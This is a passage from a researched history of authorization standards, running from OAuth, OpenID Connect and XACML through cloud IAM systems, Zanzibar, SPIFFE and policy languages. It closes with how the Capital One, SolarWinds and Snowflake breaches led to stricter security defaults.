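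The dispute over signatures has lasted longer. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) says a bearer token works a little like cash. The IETF had by then approved one way to tie a token to a cryptographic key that the app controls. In September 2026, fourteen years after Hammer resigned, the OAuth working group discussed another, based on signed requests. The group was again considering part of Hammer's case, after its standard had spread without it.

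OAuth 2.0 also lacked a standard way to confirm who had logged in, and many websites wrongly used access tokens for this purpose. An access token shows only that an app may read some data. A malicious app could take a token that Dana had given it and present it to one of these websites to enter her account there. OpenID Connect, which the OpenID Foundation launched in February 2014, added a signed identity token that records who logged in, when, and which app the token is for, so a website can reject a token meant for a different app. Providers already running OAuth could add OpenID Connect as an extension because it reused OAuth's request and consent steps.

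### When roles multiply

XACML addressed a different problem, which arises when access within an organization depends on more than a person's job. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, with 1,000 employees in 20 job functions, also has ten offices and five product lines, and wants people to see only the records of their own office and product line. With roles alone, it may need 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 roles. At 50 permissions per role, it would have 50,000 permission assignments and 1,000 user assignments, slightly more than with no roles at all. Practitioners call this role explosion.

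Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request by applying rules to attributes of the requester, the resource and the circumstances. The firm can keep its 20 job functions and add two general conditions, that an employee's office and product line match the record's. It then has to keep 2,000 extra facts about its staff up to date and label every record with an office and a product line. When Dana changes offices, an administrator updates one value.

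Lockhart, who had found the role model too limited in 2003, later co-edited the official corrections to XACML listed in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2017). An XACML supporter who had worked at the bank Credit Suisse argued in *Authorization* (2013) that roles are "an arbitrary abstraction", whereas a firm can measure or assign attributes.

Attributes make some questions harder to answer, such as who can open a given invoice. An auditor can no longer just list the members of a few roles and may have to test the rules against every employee. On its project page about roles, NIST says the attribute approach can be "easy to set up but complex to manage". NIST held a workshop on the approach in 2013 and published a guide, Special Publication 800-162, in January 2014. Ferraiolo and Kuhn, who had proposed the general role model in 1992, were among its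 authors. The guide set out common definitions and the practical questions an organization should settle first, such as who vouches for each attribute. It advised federal agencies but did not require them to buy XACML products, and it came out almost eleven years after XACML was first approved.

### One rule in XACML

A short access rule for the firm's invoices might be:

- Permit the request if the requester's job is "payables clerk", the action is "read", the resource is an invoice, and the requester's office is the same as the invoice's office.

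XACML expresses such a rule in dozens of lines of XML. The standard also splits the work of applying the rule between two components. When Dana tries to open an invoice, a policy enforcement point in the accounting program holds her request and sends the details to a policy decision point, which is usually a separate service. The decision point looks up any missing attributes, such as Dana's office in the staff directory, and tests the rules. If several rules apply and conflict, another setting determines which one takes precedence. A cautious firm can let any "deny" override every "permit". The decision point returns its answer, perhaps with an instruction to log the event, and the enforcement point opens the invoice or refuses.

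This arrangement lets the firm change a rule once for every application that uses the service. The firm can still use roles, since a role can be one of the attributes, and OASIS published a guide to expressing the role standard in XACML. But every application needs an enforcement point, and each enforcement point depends on the decision service being available and fast. A page that lists 100 invoices may need 100 decisions. If the requests run one after another and each trip across the network takes 20 milliseconds, the page would take two seconds longer to load, unless the developer combined the requests or kept the decision point nearby.

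### The dispute of May 2013

OASIS approved XACML 3.0 on January 22, 2013. On May 7, Andras Cser, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, declared the standard largely dead. His post, *XACML is dead* (2013), gave seven reasons, drawn from conversations with vendors and customers. Few large companies had adopted XACML, and adopting it meant rewriting applications. In some old mainframe programs, nobody understood the existing access rules well enough to replace them. Major software packages had no place to plug in an outside decision service, and connecting one to Microsoft's SharePoint was "a nightmare". Cser also thought XACML assumed that a company managed all its users centrally, worked poorly over long network distances, and often left applications unable to explain why access was refused. He wrote that developers had chosen OAuth because it was simpler, though he acknowledged it did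 not do everything XACML did.

Ian Glazer of the rival firm Gartner replied in *Anyone can kill off a protocol* that Cser had named no alternative. He distinguished XACML from the practice of keeping access decisions outside applications, which companies had followed on mainframes for decades and would continue with or without it. Vendors were supplying more ready-made enforcement points and translating XACML rules into the language Windows used. Versions of the interface suited to modern web applications were coming. Glazer also cited a colleague's forecast that by 2016 companies would meet 80% of their needs for detailed access control by combining XACML-style policies with existing enforcement points.

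*Another dead body in IT*, from KuppingerCole, a third analyst firm, warned that without a standard a company could tie all its applications to one vendor's interface for decades. But the firm acknowledged that the approach required changes to application code and developers' habits, which it called "a long journey". One of its own analysts had declared SAML dead the year before, and SAML remained in wide use, so such an announcement proved little by itself.

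Neither side published a count of XACML users, but the other evidence mostly favors Cser on adoption. The Register's *Analysts brawl over 'death' of markup language* (2013) noted that the technology news site had mentioned XACML only once before. In *Is XACML the Esperanto of IT Security?* (2013), Edward Killeen, head of marketing at an identity software company, wrote that when asked whether his product supported XACML, he answered "we will when application vendors do". Helemski, a vendor sympathetic to the standard, thought in *XACML* (2017) that events had proved Forrester wrong because XACML was still alive and gaining supporters, but conceded that it had not been widely adopted. Glazer was right that the practice could outlive the standard, but that was little help to a firm waiting for its software suppliers to support XACML.

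### Why one spread and the other did not

The Credit Suisse account is useful because its author wanted XACML to succeed and helped fund an early product. Developers at the bank often treated access control as an afterthought and ran into trouble with auditors a couple of years after an application went live. The bank therefore funded a prototype from a new company, Securent, and supplied a large application to test it. In 2008 the author hoped XACML services would become as common as company directories such as Microsoft's Active Directory, but by 2013 he thought they never would.

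OAuth and XACML required very different work from their first adopters. A provider adopting OAuth had to build a consent page and a service to issue tokens, and an app developer had to add a redirect and a few web requests. Bray had written those requests both by hand and with a library. A company adopting XACML had to find the permission checks in an application and replace them with calls to the decision service, then repeat that work for each additional application.

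OAuth was also useful with only two participants. Once one photo site and one printing service supported it, their shared customers could stop handing over passwords. A bank could benefit from XACML in programs it had written itself, but most of the programs it bought did not support it. Software vendors saw little demand for that support because few customers had an XACML service, and customers had little reason to buy one without it. Active Directory had avoided this problem, as the Credit Suisse author observed, because companies already needed it for their Windows computers and could reuse it for other purposes.

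Complexity explains less than Forrester's comparison suggests. SAML was complicated, used XML, and came from the same consortium within three months of XACML, yet it spread. Developers found OAuth 1.0's signatures difficult, but large web companies still adopted it. Adoption seems to depend on how much of the complexity an ordinary developer has to face. Libraries hid most of OAuth's complexity. XACML began with a format for rules and requests but no standard way for a program to call the decision service. An open programming interface appeared only in 2009, and the simpler web versions were still in preparation in 2013.

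Support from dominant platforms clearly helped OAuth. Google could make it a condition of access to data that developers wanted, and Facebook and Microsoft employees helped write version 2.0. XACML had large backers too, since IBM and Oracle both sold products for this kind of access control, but those products were optional additions. Microsoft did not build XACML into SharePoint, and Windows had its own policy language. Even a purchase by a large company could do harm. After Cisco bought Securent, the Credit Suisse author recalled, the product stopped advancing and its competitors no longer had to hurry.

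These advantages occurred together, so two cases are not enough to tell how much each contributed. On Roper's argument, platform power alone might have been enough. That would explain version 2.0 better than it would explain the first specification, which a small group of web developers wrote to solve a shared problem.

SAML and OAuth both connect organizations that do not control each other's software, so the two sides need at least some agreement on what to send. XACML mostly governed decisions within a single company, which could write its own service instead. In the Credit Suisse account, once an in-house system was good enough, it became harder to justify buying a standard one. Roles also govern decisions within a company, but they spread as a way of organizing permissions that each vendor could build differently. Attribute-based control could spread in the same way without XACML.

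Formal approval did not determine which standard was widely adopted. OASIS had approved XACML ten years before Cser's post, but its use never reached half of large organizations. Twitter and Yahoo were already using OAuth 1.0 when the IETF documented it, and Google required OAuth 2.0 for many of its services before the IETF approved it. It is hard to establish when half of organizations were using OAuth, because many got it as part of online services they had bought for other reasons.

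## Cloud providers' permission systems, 2010 to 2022

Cloud providers rent out computing and storage over the internet. They wrote these services themselves, so they could build a permission check into every request and avoid the rewriting that held back XACML. Between 2010 and 2017, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Kubernetes project each released a permission system. The four systems have much in common, but no standards body approved a shared specification for them, and a policy written for one does not work in another.

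### Four launches

Amazon Web Services (AWS) originally gave each customer account what the developer Eric Hammond called "a single key that gave complete access and control over all resources". If a firm had ten developers and three programs, they all had to share that key. On September 2, 2010, AWS (2010) announced a preview of its Identity and Access Management (IAM) service, which let customers create separate users with their own credentials and permissions, though at first only by writing code.

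General release followed in early May 2011. The launch post, AWS's *IAM*, explained that a user could stand for a person, an organization or an application, and that new users had no permissions. The system already covered 15 other Amazon services, and customers did not have to change their application code. Every request now went through IAM, so adoption was close to automatic. But adoption did not guarantee strict permissions, and the post's own example let a backup program perform every storage action on every storage area in the account.

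Microsoft's Azure had the same problem for longer. Gill (2015) wrote that before role-based access control, customers could let people manage Azure only by giving them full control of an entire subscription, the unit in which customers buy the service. Microsoft's *Role-based access control in Azure Preview portal* (2014) announced a first version on September 10, 2014, with three roles, Owner, Contributor and Reader. Customers could assign each role for a whole subscription, a group of resources or a single database. Microsoft made the feature generally available on October 12, 2015, by which time it was the top request from customers considering Azure as their main cloud. Gill gave the example of a project team that ran its own virtual machines but could connect them only to networks that a central team managed. Microsoft's *General availability* (2016) announced roles that customers could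 define themselves.

Google's cloud had owner, editor and viewer roles that applied to everything in a project. Google Cloud's *IAM release notes* date the beta of its more detailed system to March 8, 2016. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud Platform now offers identity and access management roles for users* described the new system as a tool for big companies. Custom roles became generally available in January 2018.

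Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications across many machines. Google started the project, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry consortium, has managed it since July 2015. Its role-based access control system reached beta in version 1.6 and became stable in version 1.8, released on September 28, 2017 (Kerner, 2017, *Kubernetes 1.8 Improves Security With Role-Based Access Control*). It was already on by default in many installations during the beta.

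### How Amazon decides a request

An Amazon policy is a short document in JSON, a text format for structured data. Suppose Dana's firm keeps its invoices in a storage area, which Amazon calls a bucket, and attaches this policy to her user:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::firm-invoices/*"
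    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::firm-invoices/closed/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

"GetObject" means reading a file, "PutObject" means saving one, and the asterisk matches any name. The first statement lets Dana read and save invoices. The second stops her from saving anything in the folder for closed accounts.

AWS (2025) gives three basic rules for evaluating a request. Every request starts out denied, except those from the account's all-powerful root user. A matching "allow" statement can permit the request. A matching "deny" statement overrides any number of allows. For Dana, this means:

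- Reading closed/march.pdf: permitted, because the first statement allows reading and the second covers only saving.
- Saving open/april.pdf: permitted, because only the first statement matches.
- Saving closed/march.pdf: refused, because both statements match and the deny wins.
- Deleting open/april.pdf: refused, because neither statement matches and the default applies.

The order of the statements doesn't matter. XACML offered "deny overrides" as one of several ways to resolve conflicts, and Amazon made it the only one. A firm can therefore prohibit something once and know that no later grant will override it, but a careless prohibition is just as hard to override. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) works through a policy that denies a user every bucket with "log" in its name. The rule correctly keeps him out of a logging bucket, but it would also keep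 him out of one called "catalog".

A bucket can have its own policy as well, much like an ACL. For most resources within one account, an allow in either the user's policy or the bucket's is enough. Other policies only set limits. A company can restrict whole accounts, put a "permissions boundary" on one user or role, or narrow a single session. If I and B are the requests that the identity's and the bucket's policies allow, O, P and S are what the organization, boundary and session limits leave open, and D is everything that any policy explicitly denies, then for a typical role session:

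Permitted requests = ((I ∪ B) ∩ O ∩ P ∩ S) − D

A limit the firm has not set excludes nothing. As an exception to the formula, a grant that the bucket's policy makes directly to a user or one particular session bypasses P and S. An administrator who has put a boundary on Dana's user therefore still has to check the bucket policies to know everything Dana can do.

Amazon's policies can also compare attributes, which Amazon calls tags. AWS's *Define permissions based on attributes with ABAC authorization* uses a project named Star as an example. With roles alone, an administrator has to update the Star policy whenever the project gets a new server. With tags, one policy permits access whenever the project tag on the requester matches the tag on the resource, so a new server needs only the right tag. The risk is that anyone who can change tags can also change access. Google released similar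 conditions for general use in February 2020. The large cloud providers thus adopted attribute-based control without XACML.

### Roles that programs take on

A program on a rented server needs credentials to read from storage. Firms had to copy keys to each server and replace them regularly, which was difficult when the number of servers rose and fell automatically. In June 2012, AWS (2012) introduced roles for its virtual servers. Drawing on the account by Samuelsson, in *IAM roles for EC2 instances*, the process has five steps:

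1. Setup: an administrator creates a role with two policies. The trust policy names who may assume the role, in this case Amazon's virtual-server service. The permissions policy lists what the role may do.
2. Launch: the firm starts a server with that role attached.
3. Delivery: Amazon makes temporary credentials available at an address that programs on the server can reach.
4. Use: Amazon's software library fetches the credentials and uses them to sign the program's requests.
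5. Renewal: Amazon supplies new credentials before the old ones expire, several times a day.

The developer no longer has to put a key in the code. Stolen credentials soon stop working, but a thief can use them until then. Any software that can reach the address can request them, which is how an attacker obtained credentials at the bank Capital One in 2019.

People and programs elsewhere can assume a role by asking Amazon's token service for temporary credentials, which consist of a key identifier, a secret key and a security token (AWS, *AssumeRole*). The credentials last at least 15 minutes and one hour by default, and an administrator can allow up to 12 hours. If one role assumes another, the limit is one hour. Employees can exchange a login from their company's system for these credentials through SAML or OpenID Connect. Amazon opened the service to existing corporate identities in August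 2011 (AWS, 2011).

In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 model, a role was a job function, and users kept their own identity while using it, whereas an Amazon role is itself an identity. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that a user who assumes a role temporarily gives up their own permissions and gets them back on leaving it. An Amazon role also need not match a job. A server can assume one, and so can an outside auditor whose company is named in the role's trust policy. AWS warns that a job-function role "is distinct from an IAM role". A firm that wants role-based control in the older sense writes a policy for each job and attaches it to users, groups or Amazon roles.

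Taking on one role at a time resembles the rule in Security-Enhanced Linux that Li and colleagues wanted the 2004 standard to accept. It also complicates the records, because once Dana assumes a role, they show the role's session as the requester. By default, Dana chooses the session's name, so an investigator may have to find the earlier log entry that shows who assumed the role.

The other three systems use "role" in a sense closer to the 1992 one, as a set of permissions that an administrator assigns to people, groups or programs. They differ more in how they handle prohibitions.

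| System | Preview or beta | What a role is | Rules that deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon IAM | September 2010 | An identity that a person or program assumes temporarily (from 2012) | Yes, from the start |
| Azure RBAC | September 2014 | A set of permissions assigned for a subscription, group or resource | Mostly limited to rules that Microsoft's own services create |
| Google Cloud IAM | March 2016 | A set of permissions granted on a project or resource | General release in October 2022 |
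| Kubernetes RBAC | Version 1.6, 2017 | A set of permissions bound across the installation or in one part of it | None |

Kubernetes (2017) describes its rules as "purely additive", meaning that they can grant access but not deny it. If an administrator gives the group "infra" the "edit" role in the development area, its members can change things there but cannot even list what is running in production. An auditor can add up the grants without looking for exceptions, but an administrator who wants to exclude one contractor must arrange the grants to leave that person out. The name and basic idea of role-based access control spread further than the 2004 standard's full definition. Kubernetes, for example, lacks the sessions that the standard put in its mandatory core, so a user's roles are always active.

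All four systems give programs their own identities. Kubernetes and Google's cloud call these service accounts. Google released an interface for short-lived service-account credentials in beta in June 2018. Kubernetes recommended a separate account for each application, because applications that share an account share any permissions an administrator gives it.

### Zanzibar and its copies

Job roles help little in deciding who can open one shared document among billions. Google built a single system, Zanzibar, to make these decisions for hundreds of its services, including Calendar and Drive. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) presented it at a systems conference.

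Zanzibar stores permissions as relationships. Each record joins an object, a relation and a user, in the form object#relation@user. The user part can also refer to everyone who has some relation to another object. The firm might store three records:

- group:accounts#member@dana: Dana belongs to the accounts group.
- folder:finance#viewer@group:accounts#member: members of that group can view the finance folder.
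- doc:budget#parent@folder:finance: the budget is in that folder.

Under a general rule, anyone who can view a folder can view the documents in it. When Dana opens the budget, Zanzibar follows the records from the document to its folder, from the folder to the group, and from the group to Dana. No single record links Dana to the budget. If she leaves the group, removing the one record of her membership ends her access to everything she could reach only through the group.

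Researchers call this relationship-based access control. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) writes a record as a triple (o, ℓ, x), where o is an object, ℓ is a relation, and x is a user or another object. The model also works for physical devices. In an example from *Identity and Access Management for the Computing Continuum* (2025), someone with "write" access to a smart home automatically gets write access to the lights and security cameras inside.

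Zanzibar is in effect a very large collection of ACLs whose entries can point to other lists. AuthZed's *Google Zanzibar* puts the total at more than 2 trillion, with 95% of checks answered in under 10 milliseconds and 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. *Google Zanzibar Deep Dive*, by the developer kt, gives the load as ten million checks a second. Google reported these figures itself, and outsiders cannot test the system, but they indicate that a central decision service need not be slow.

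Old copies of the lists create a subtler danger. Suppose Dana removes a colleague from a folder and then adds a confidential file. If a distant data center still has the old list, the colleague can read the new file. To prevent this, the application obtains a time marker when content changes and stores it with the content. Later checks that include the marker must use permissions at least that recent. Other checks can use slightly older data, which is part of why they are fast. AuthZed's description of removals as taking effect everywhere immediately is therefore too broad.

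Google published Zanzibar's design but not its code. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, grew out of the paper. Its chief executive, Jake Moshenko, said in *Jake Moshenko on Zanzibar* (2021) that the paper was worth "dropping everything and forming a company around". The company's open-source version is SpiceDB. OpenFGA, another open-source system, began at the login company Auth0 and added conditions to relationships, such as a time limit, which Zanzibar's basic model lacked. SpiceDB and OpenFGA use records much like Google's but have their own languages for the general rules, so a customer who switches between them has to rewrite those rules.

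### How a program proves what it is

A cloud provider can identify programs on its own servers fairly easily, but identifying a firm's programs is harder when the firm also runs some in its own data center or with a second provider. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a set of open specifications for workload identity, meaning an identity issued to a running program. The SPIRE software implements these specifications.

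Suppose the firm's payments program needs to call its ledger program. With SPIRE, the payments program gets its identity as follows:

1. An administrator registers a name, such as spiffe://firm.example/payments, and the properties a program must have to receive it. One property might be a particular Kubernetes service account.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
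3. The payments program asks the helper for an identity. It presents no password or key.
4. The helper asks the operating system and Kubernetes about the program that made the request and compares the answers with the registered properties.
5. If they match, the program receives a private key and a certificate, which by default lasts an hour. The helper replaces both before they expire.

The ledger program has a certificate too, so each program can check the other before they exchange data. Using certificates avoids the problem of the first secret, which arises when a program needs a password to fetch its other passwords and someone still has to protect that one. But an attacker who takes over the payments program also gets its identity. A certificate establishes only which program is calling, so the ledger still needs its own rules about what the payments program may do.

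Joe Beda, a co-creator of Kubernetes, outlined the idea for SPIFFE in 2016. The start-up Scytale led much of the early development, and the first specifications and software were public by the end of 2017. The CNCF accepted SPIFFE and SPIRE in 2018, promoted them to its middle level in 2020, and announced in September 2022 that they had "graduated", its term for mature projects. Graduation depends on how widely organizations use a project and how well its contributors run it, not on a vote to approve a specification, so it did not make SPIFFE a formal standard. But SPIFFE did build on formal standards, including the X.509 format that websites use for their certificates.

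Google later offered SPIFFE-based identities to programs on its own virtual servers. The preview came in February 2024, and Google Cloud dates the general release to July 27, 2026. Some proposals for identifying AI agents also start from SPIFFE.

### Two policy languages for customers' own software

The company Styra created Open Policy Agent in 2016, and it became a graduated CNCF project in early 2021. It divides the work as XACML does, and its decision engine can run on the same machine as the application, which avoids most of the network delay. Unlike XACML, it also had a ready-made place to enforce its decisions, because Kubernetes lets an outside service review a change before accepting it. A company could therefore block, say, software from an unapproved source without rewriting any applications. Open Policy Agent's policy language, Rego, is flexible but takes time to learn.

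Amazon released the policy language Cedar as open source in 2023. *Cedar* (2024) describes the language's policies as analyzable by software, for example to prove that a rewritten policy permits nothing the old one refused. Cedar follows the same logic as Amazon's IAM, with "permit" and "forbid" in place of "allow" and "deny".

### What customers can move between clouds

Each large provider has a different name for even a simple action like reading a stored file. Amazon's is "s3:GetObject", Google's is "storage.objects.get", and Azure's is a path that starts with "Microsoft.Storage". A translation tool could match those names, but the systems also attach permissions in different places and treat prohibitions differently. Google had no direct equivalent of Amazon's deny statement until 2022. A firm that moves to another provider therefore has to redesign its permissions and test them.

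Logins move between clouds much more easily. The same company directory can sign Dana in to all three clouds through SAML or OpenID Connect. Programs gained a similar option when Google released workload identity federation for general use in April 2021. A program running at Amazon can use its Amazon identity to get short-lived Google credentials, without storing a Google key.

Kubernetes roles can also move between providers, because every large provider offers Kubernetes and all its versions accept the same role files. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) compare Kubernetes to POSIX, the standard that let programs run on different versions of Unix. They argue that both eras began with experiment, moved to agreement on a few basic concepts, and then consolidated. Steinder and Franke work at IBM, which sells a version of Kubernetes. Their argument holds for running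 applications but less well for permissions. Kubernetes roles only control access to Kubernetes itself, so an application that also reads from Amazon's storage still needs an Amazon policy, which its owner has to replace when the application moves to another provider.

The providers had little reason to close this gap. Farrell and Simcoe found that the seller of a dominant product tends to resist designs that make it easier for customers to leave. Amazon's preview came four years before Microsoft's, and its customers had written many policies by the time Microsoft's appeared. Microsoft and Google might have gained from a common language that made switching easier, but each had its own services to describe and its own user directory to build on. None of the three needed outside agreement, because each controlled both its policy language and the services that enforced it. The providers did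 not publish their reasons, so this explanation is inferred from their incentives, and the differences between their products might have been enough to keep the languages separate.

The providers' choices fit this explanation fairly well. They accepted shared standards for logins, where compatibility brought in customers who already had a company directory. They offered Kubernetes because customers wanted to run the same applications in several places. They kept their own policy languages for the services they sold. Even Cedar follows this pattern, since Amazon gave it away for customers to use in their own applications while its storage and server services continued to use the older JSON policy language.

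## Breaches, government orders and secure defaults, 2019 to 2025

By 2019, cloud customers could get most of the access controls they needed, but many had not turned on the stricter ones. Someone had already described or built the main remedy before each of three breaches: the theft of customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the tampering with SolarWinds software in 2020, and the thefts from customers of the data company Snowflake in 2024. This timing weakens the breaches' apparent support for the common view that only a serious breach gets customers to adopt stricter controls, and that breaches therefore create security standards.

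A breach can lead a vendor to add a control as an option or turn it on by default, or lead a government or insurer to require it. Years can pass between these steps, and adding a control only as an option often changes very little.

### Capital One and Amazon's credential service

At Capital One, an attacker exploited a misconfigured firewall to obtain the temporary credentials that Amazon supplies to programs on its virtual servers, then used them to copy the bank's files. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery because the server makes a request that the attacker chose. Amazon's credential service could not distinguish such a request from a genuine one.

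Capital One dates the theft of its data to March 22 and 23, 2019. It learned of the weakness on July 17, when an outside researcher reported it. The theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of whom had applied for credit cards. The stolen data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers.

In October 2019, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Amazon had engaged in an unfair business practice by not including a mandatory defense that its main competitors already had. They wrote that Google had included such protection since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*. The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers* adds that a security expert had emailed Amazon in 2018 to recommend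 its competitors' approach, and that an Amazon official had promised to consider it. Amazon called the senators' claim baseless and pointed to the bank's firewall.

On November 19, less than a month after the letter, Amazon released a stricter version of the service. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that a program must first open a session with a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. The program receives a secret token and includes it in every later request. By default, the network message that carries the token cannot travel beyond the server. Amazon analyzed real vulnerabilities and found that this would protect against the vast majority of them.

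In its launch post, Amazon called the old version "fully secure" and did not mention Capital One, so the main evidence that the breach prompted the change is the timing. Amazon also left both versions on, so customers who wanted the protection had to turn off the old version on each server.

Few customers did. In September 2022, almost three years later, Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) found that 93% of virtual servers still accepted the old version. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, examined more than 600 of its customers and blamed the result on the lack of a secure default.

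Amazon changed the defaults in stages. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) lists changes made that year. A new edition of Amazon's own operating system required the stricter version from March, and Amazon made a similar change in November for servers that customers start through the quick-launch page. It planned to extend the rule to new types of server in mid-2024. In March 2024 it also let customers make the stricter version their own default, but this did not affect servers already running (AWS, 2024).

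Use grew much faster in this period. The share of servers that required the stricter version rose from 7% in 2022 to 21% in 2023, according to Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement*, and reached 32% in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) put it at half. All these figures come from Datadog's customers, and the 2022 sample was smaller than the later ones, so the first increase is only approximate. Growing awareness may also explain part of that increase, since Amazon had changed only one major default by the time of the 2023 figure.

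The difference between new and old servers is better evidence that defaults mattered. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks required the stricter version, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Most new servers still did not require it, because Amazon's new defaults covered only some ways of starting a server.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The OCC (2020) faulted the bank for moving important systems to the cloud without an effective way to assess the risks, and for correcting the problems too slowly. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) described the fine as the agency's first significant penalty of this kind. The fine gave other banks a reason to examine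 their cloud settings, but it did not oblige Amazon's other customers to change anything.

### SolarWinds and zero trust

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in Orion's updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed one. The security firm FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the operation that December. In February 2021, the White House said the attackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

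Much of the government's response concerned zero trust, the principle that being on an organization's network should not give anyone access. On an older office network, an employee might reach dozens of systems just by plugging in her laptop at her desk. Under zero trust, wherever she connects from, each system checks who she is, whether the laptop is secure and whether she needs what she is asking for.

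John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester, popularized the term "zero trust" in 2010. Google redesigned its employees' access along similar lines after a 2009 intrusion and began publishing the design in 2014. NIST released a draft guide in September 2019 and the final version, Special Publication 800-207, in August 2020, four months before FireEye discovered the SolarWinds breach. The guide separates the component that decides on a request from the component that enforces the decision, as XACML had done.

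On May 12, 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which gave federal agencies 60 days to plan a move to zero trust and 180 days to adopt encryption and multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. The order directed agencies to draw on NIST's existing migration steps in their zero trust plans. White House memorandum M-22-09, issued on January 26, 2022, set specific goals for agencies to meet by the end of September 2024. One was for staff to log in with credentials that a fake website could not steal.

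The order's provisions on zero trust and multifactor authentication only loosely fit the SolarWinds attack. Customers install an update because it comes from an approved supplier. Zero trust can limit what an attacker reaches afterward, but it does not reveal that someone has altered the update. In some networks the attackers also forged the signed login statements that SAML uses, which let them bypass the second factor at any service that accepted the forgeries. Other parts of the order addressed tampering more directly by setting requirements for how suppliers build software. SolarWinds was not the order's only cause, since the White House also cited attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers and the Colonial Pipeline fuel network when announcing it.

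It is unclear how much the order and memorandum changed actual use. Zero trust is a set of principles that no single vendor can put in place, and an agency can meet some of them but not others. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes zero-trust systems as "increasingly common" but says that some of their central practices, such as granting access only when someone needs it, are still not used everywhere.

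An earlier federal case has clearer numbers. A presidential directive of August 2004 required agencies to issue standard identity cards that staff could also use to log in. In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of personnel records, and its investigation later found that intruders had taken background-check data on more than 21 million people. The White House gave agencies 30 days to tighten their logins. Tony Scott, then the federal chief information officer, reported that the share of civilian agency users with strong authentication rose from 42% to 72%. The breach and the short deadline produced that increase within weeks, almost eleven years after the directive.

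### Snowflake and compulsory multi-factor login

Snowflake stores and analyzes data for other companies. In April 2024, a small group of extortionists began logging in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords, some of them several years old. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks* reported the findings of Mandiant, one of the firms investigating the thefts. Snowflake and the investigators found no evidence of a flaw in Snowflake's systems. The thieves targeted users who logged in with only a password.

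Snowflake's customers could already use multi-factor login. Penzini's *What multi-factor authentication (MFA) options are supported to enhance user authentication?* (September 2023) describes the one method Snowflake offered, an approval sent to the user's phone. Tenable's *1.4 Ensure multi-factor authentication (MFA) is turned on for all human users* explains that each user had to enroll individually, so Dana's firm could ask its staff to enroll but could not count on everyone doing so.

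Snowflake acted quickly at first. In early July 2024 it gave administrators a setting that made multi-factor login compulsory throughout an account. That October, multi-factor login became the default for people in new accounts. In December, Snowflake announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025.

Snowflake missed that date. Its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* records a later deadline of August 2026. In October 2025, the company extended that deadline to October 2026 after customers complained that the timetable was too complicated. The revised plan required everyone using a password on Snowflake's web interface to use a second factor by January 2026. Other software, such as reporting tools, could keep using passwords alone until the final phase, which Snowflake scheduled at different times for different accounts between August and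 October. Trial accounts and the accounts customers use to share data with outsiders were exempt.

Programs were harder to move off passwords than people were. A program that copies sales figures every night cannot approve a prompt on a phone, so its owner has to replace the password with a cryptographic key or a workload identity. Keboola, which runs such programs for its customers, warned them in *Action Required* (2026) that any program still using a password would start to fail. It had announced the change for August but postponed it to September, when fewer of its customers' staff would be on vacation.

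No government order set these deadlines, though Snowflake had signed a voluntary pledge by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that asked software makers, among other things, to increase the use of multi-factor login. Amazon had already announced in October 2023 that it would require a second factor for its most powerful accounts, and Microsoft announced a similar plan for Azure in mid-May 2024, about two weeks before the Snowflake thefts became widely known. Snowflake might therefore have made the change eventually without the thefts, but probably not within months.

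### Options, defaults and requirements

| Control | Incident | Available | Default | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's stricter credential service | March 2019 (Capital One) | November 2019 | In stages from March 2023, for some new servers | No specific rule |
| Zero trust | Discovered December 2020 (SolarWinds) | NIST guide, August 2020 | No single default | Order of May 2021, with later goals due in September 2024 |
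| Multi-factor login at Snowflake | From April 2024 | By September 2023 | October 2024, for new accounts | By Snowflake, scheduled for August to October 2026 |

Amazon took four years to first change its default, and Snowflake took six months. One likely reason for the difference is that Snowflake's users could enroll a phone in minutes, whereas Amazon risked breaking its customers' software. But Datadog's 2024 data suggest that Amazon's customers could have moved sooner. Over two weeks, 70% of servers used only the stricter version, but just 32% required it. The owners of the other 38% could probably have turned off the old version without disrupting anything.

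Storage defaults followed a similar pattern. Amazon began blocking public access to new storage areas by default in April 2023, and Microsoft made an equivalent change that November. According to Datadog, the share of Azure storage containers that anyone could read fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year. Amazon's share barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%, even though more storage areas had the block. A default for new storage does not affect storage that is already public, and some owners want their files to be public.

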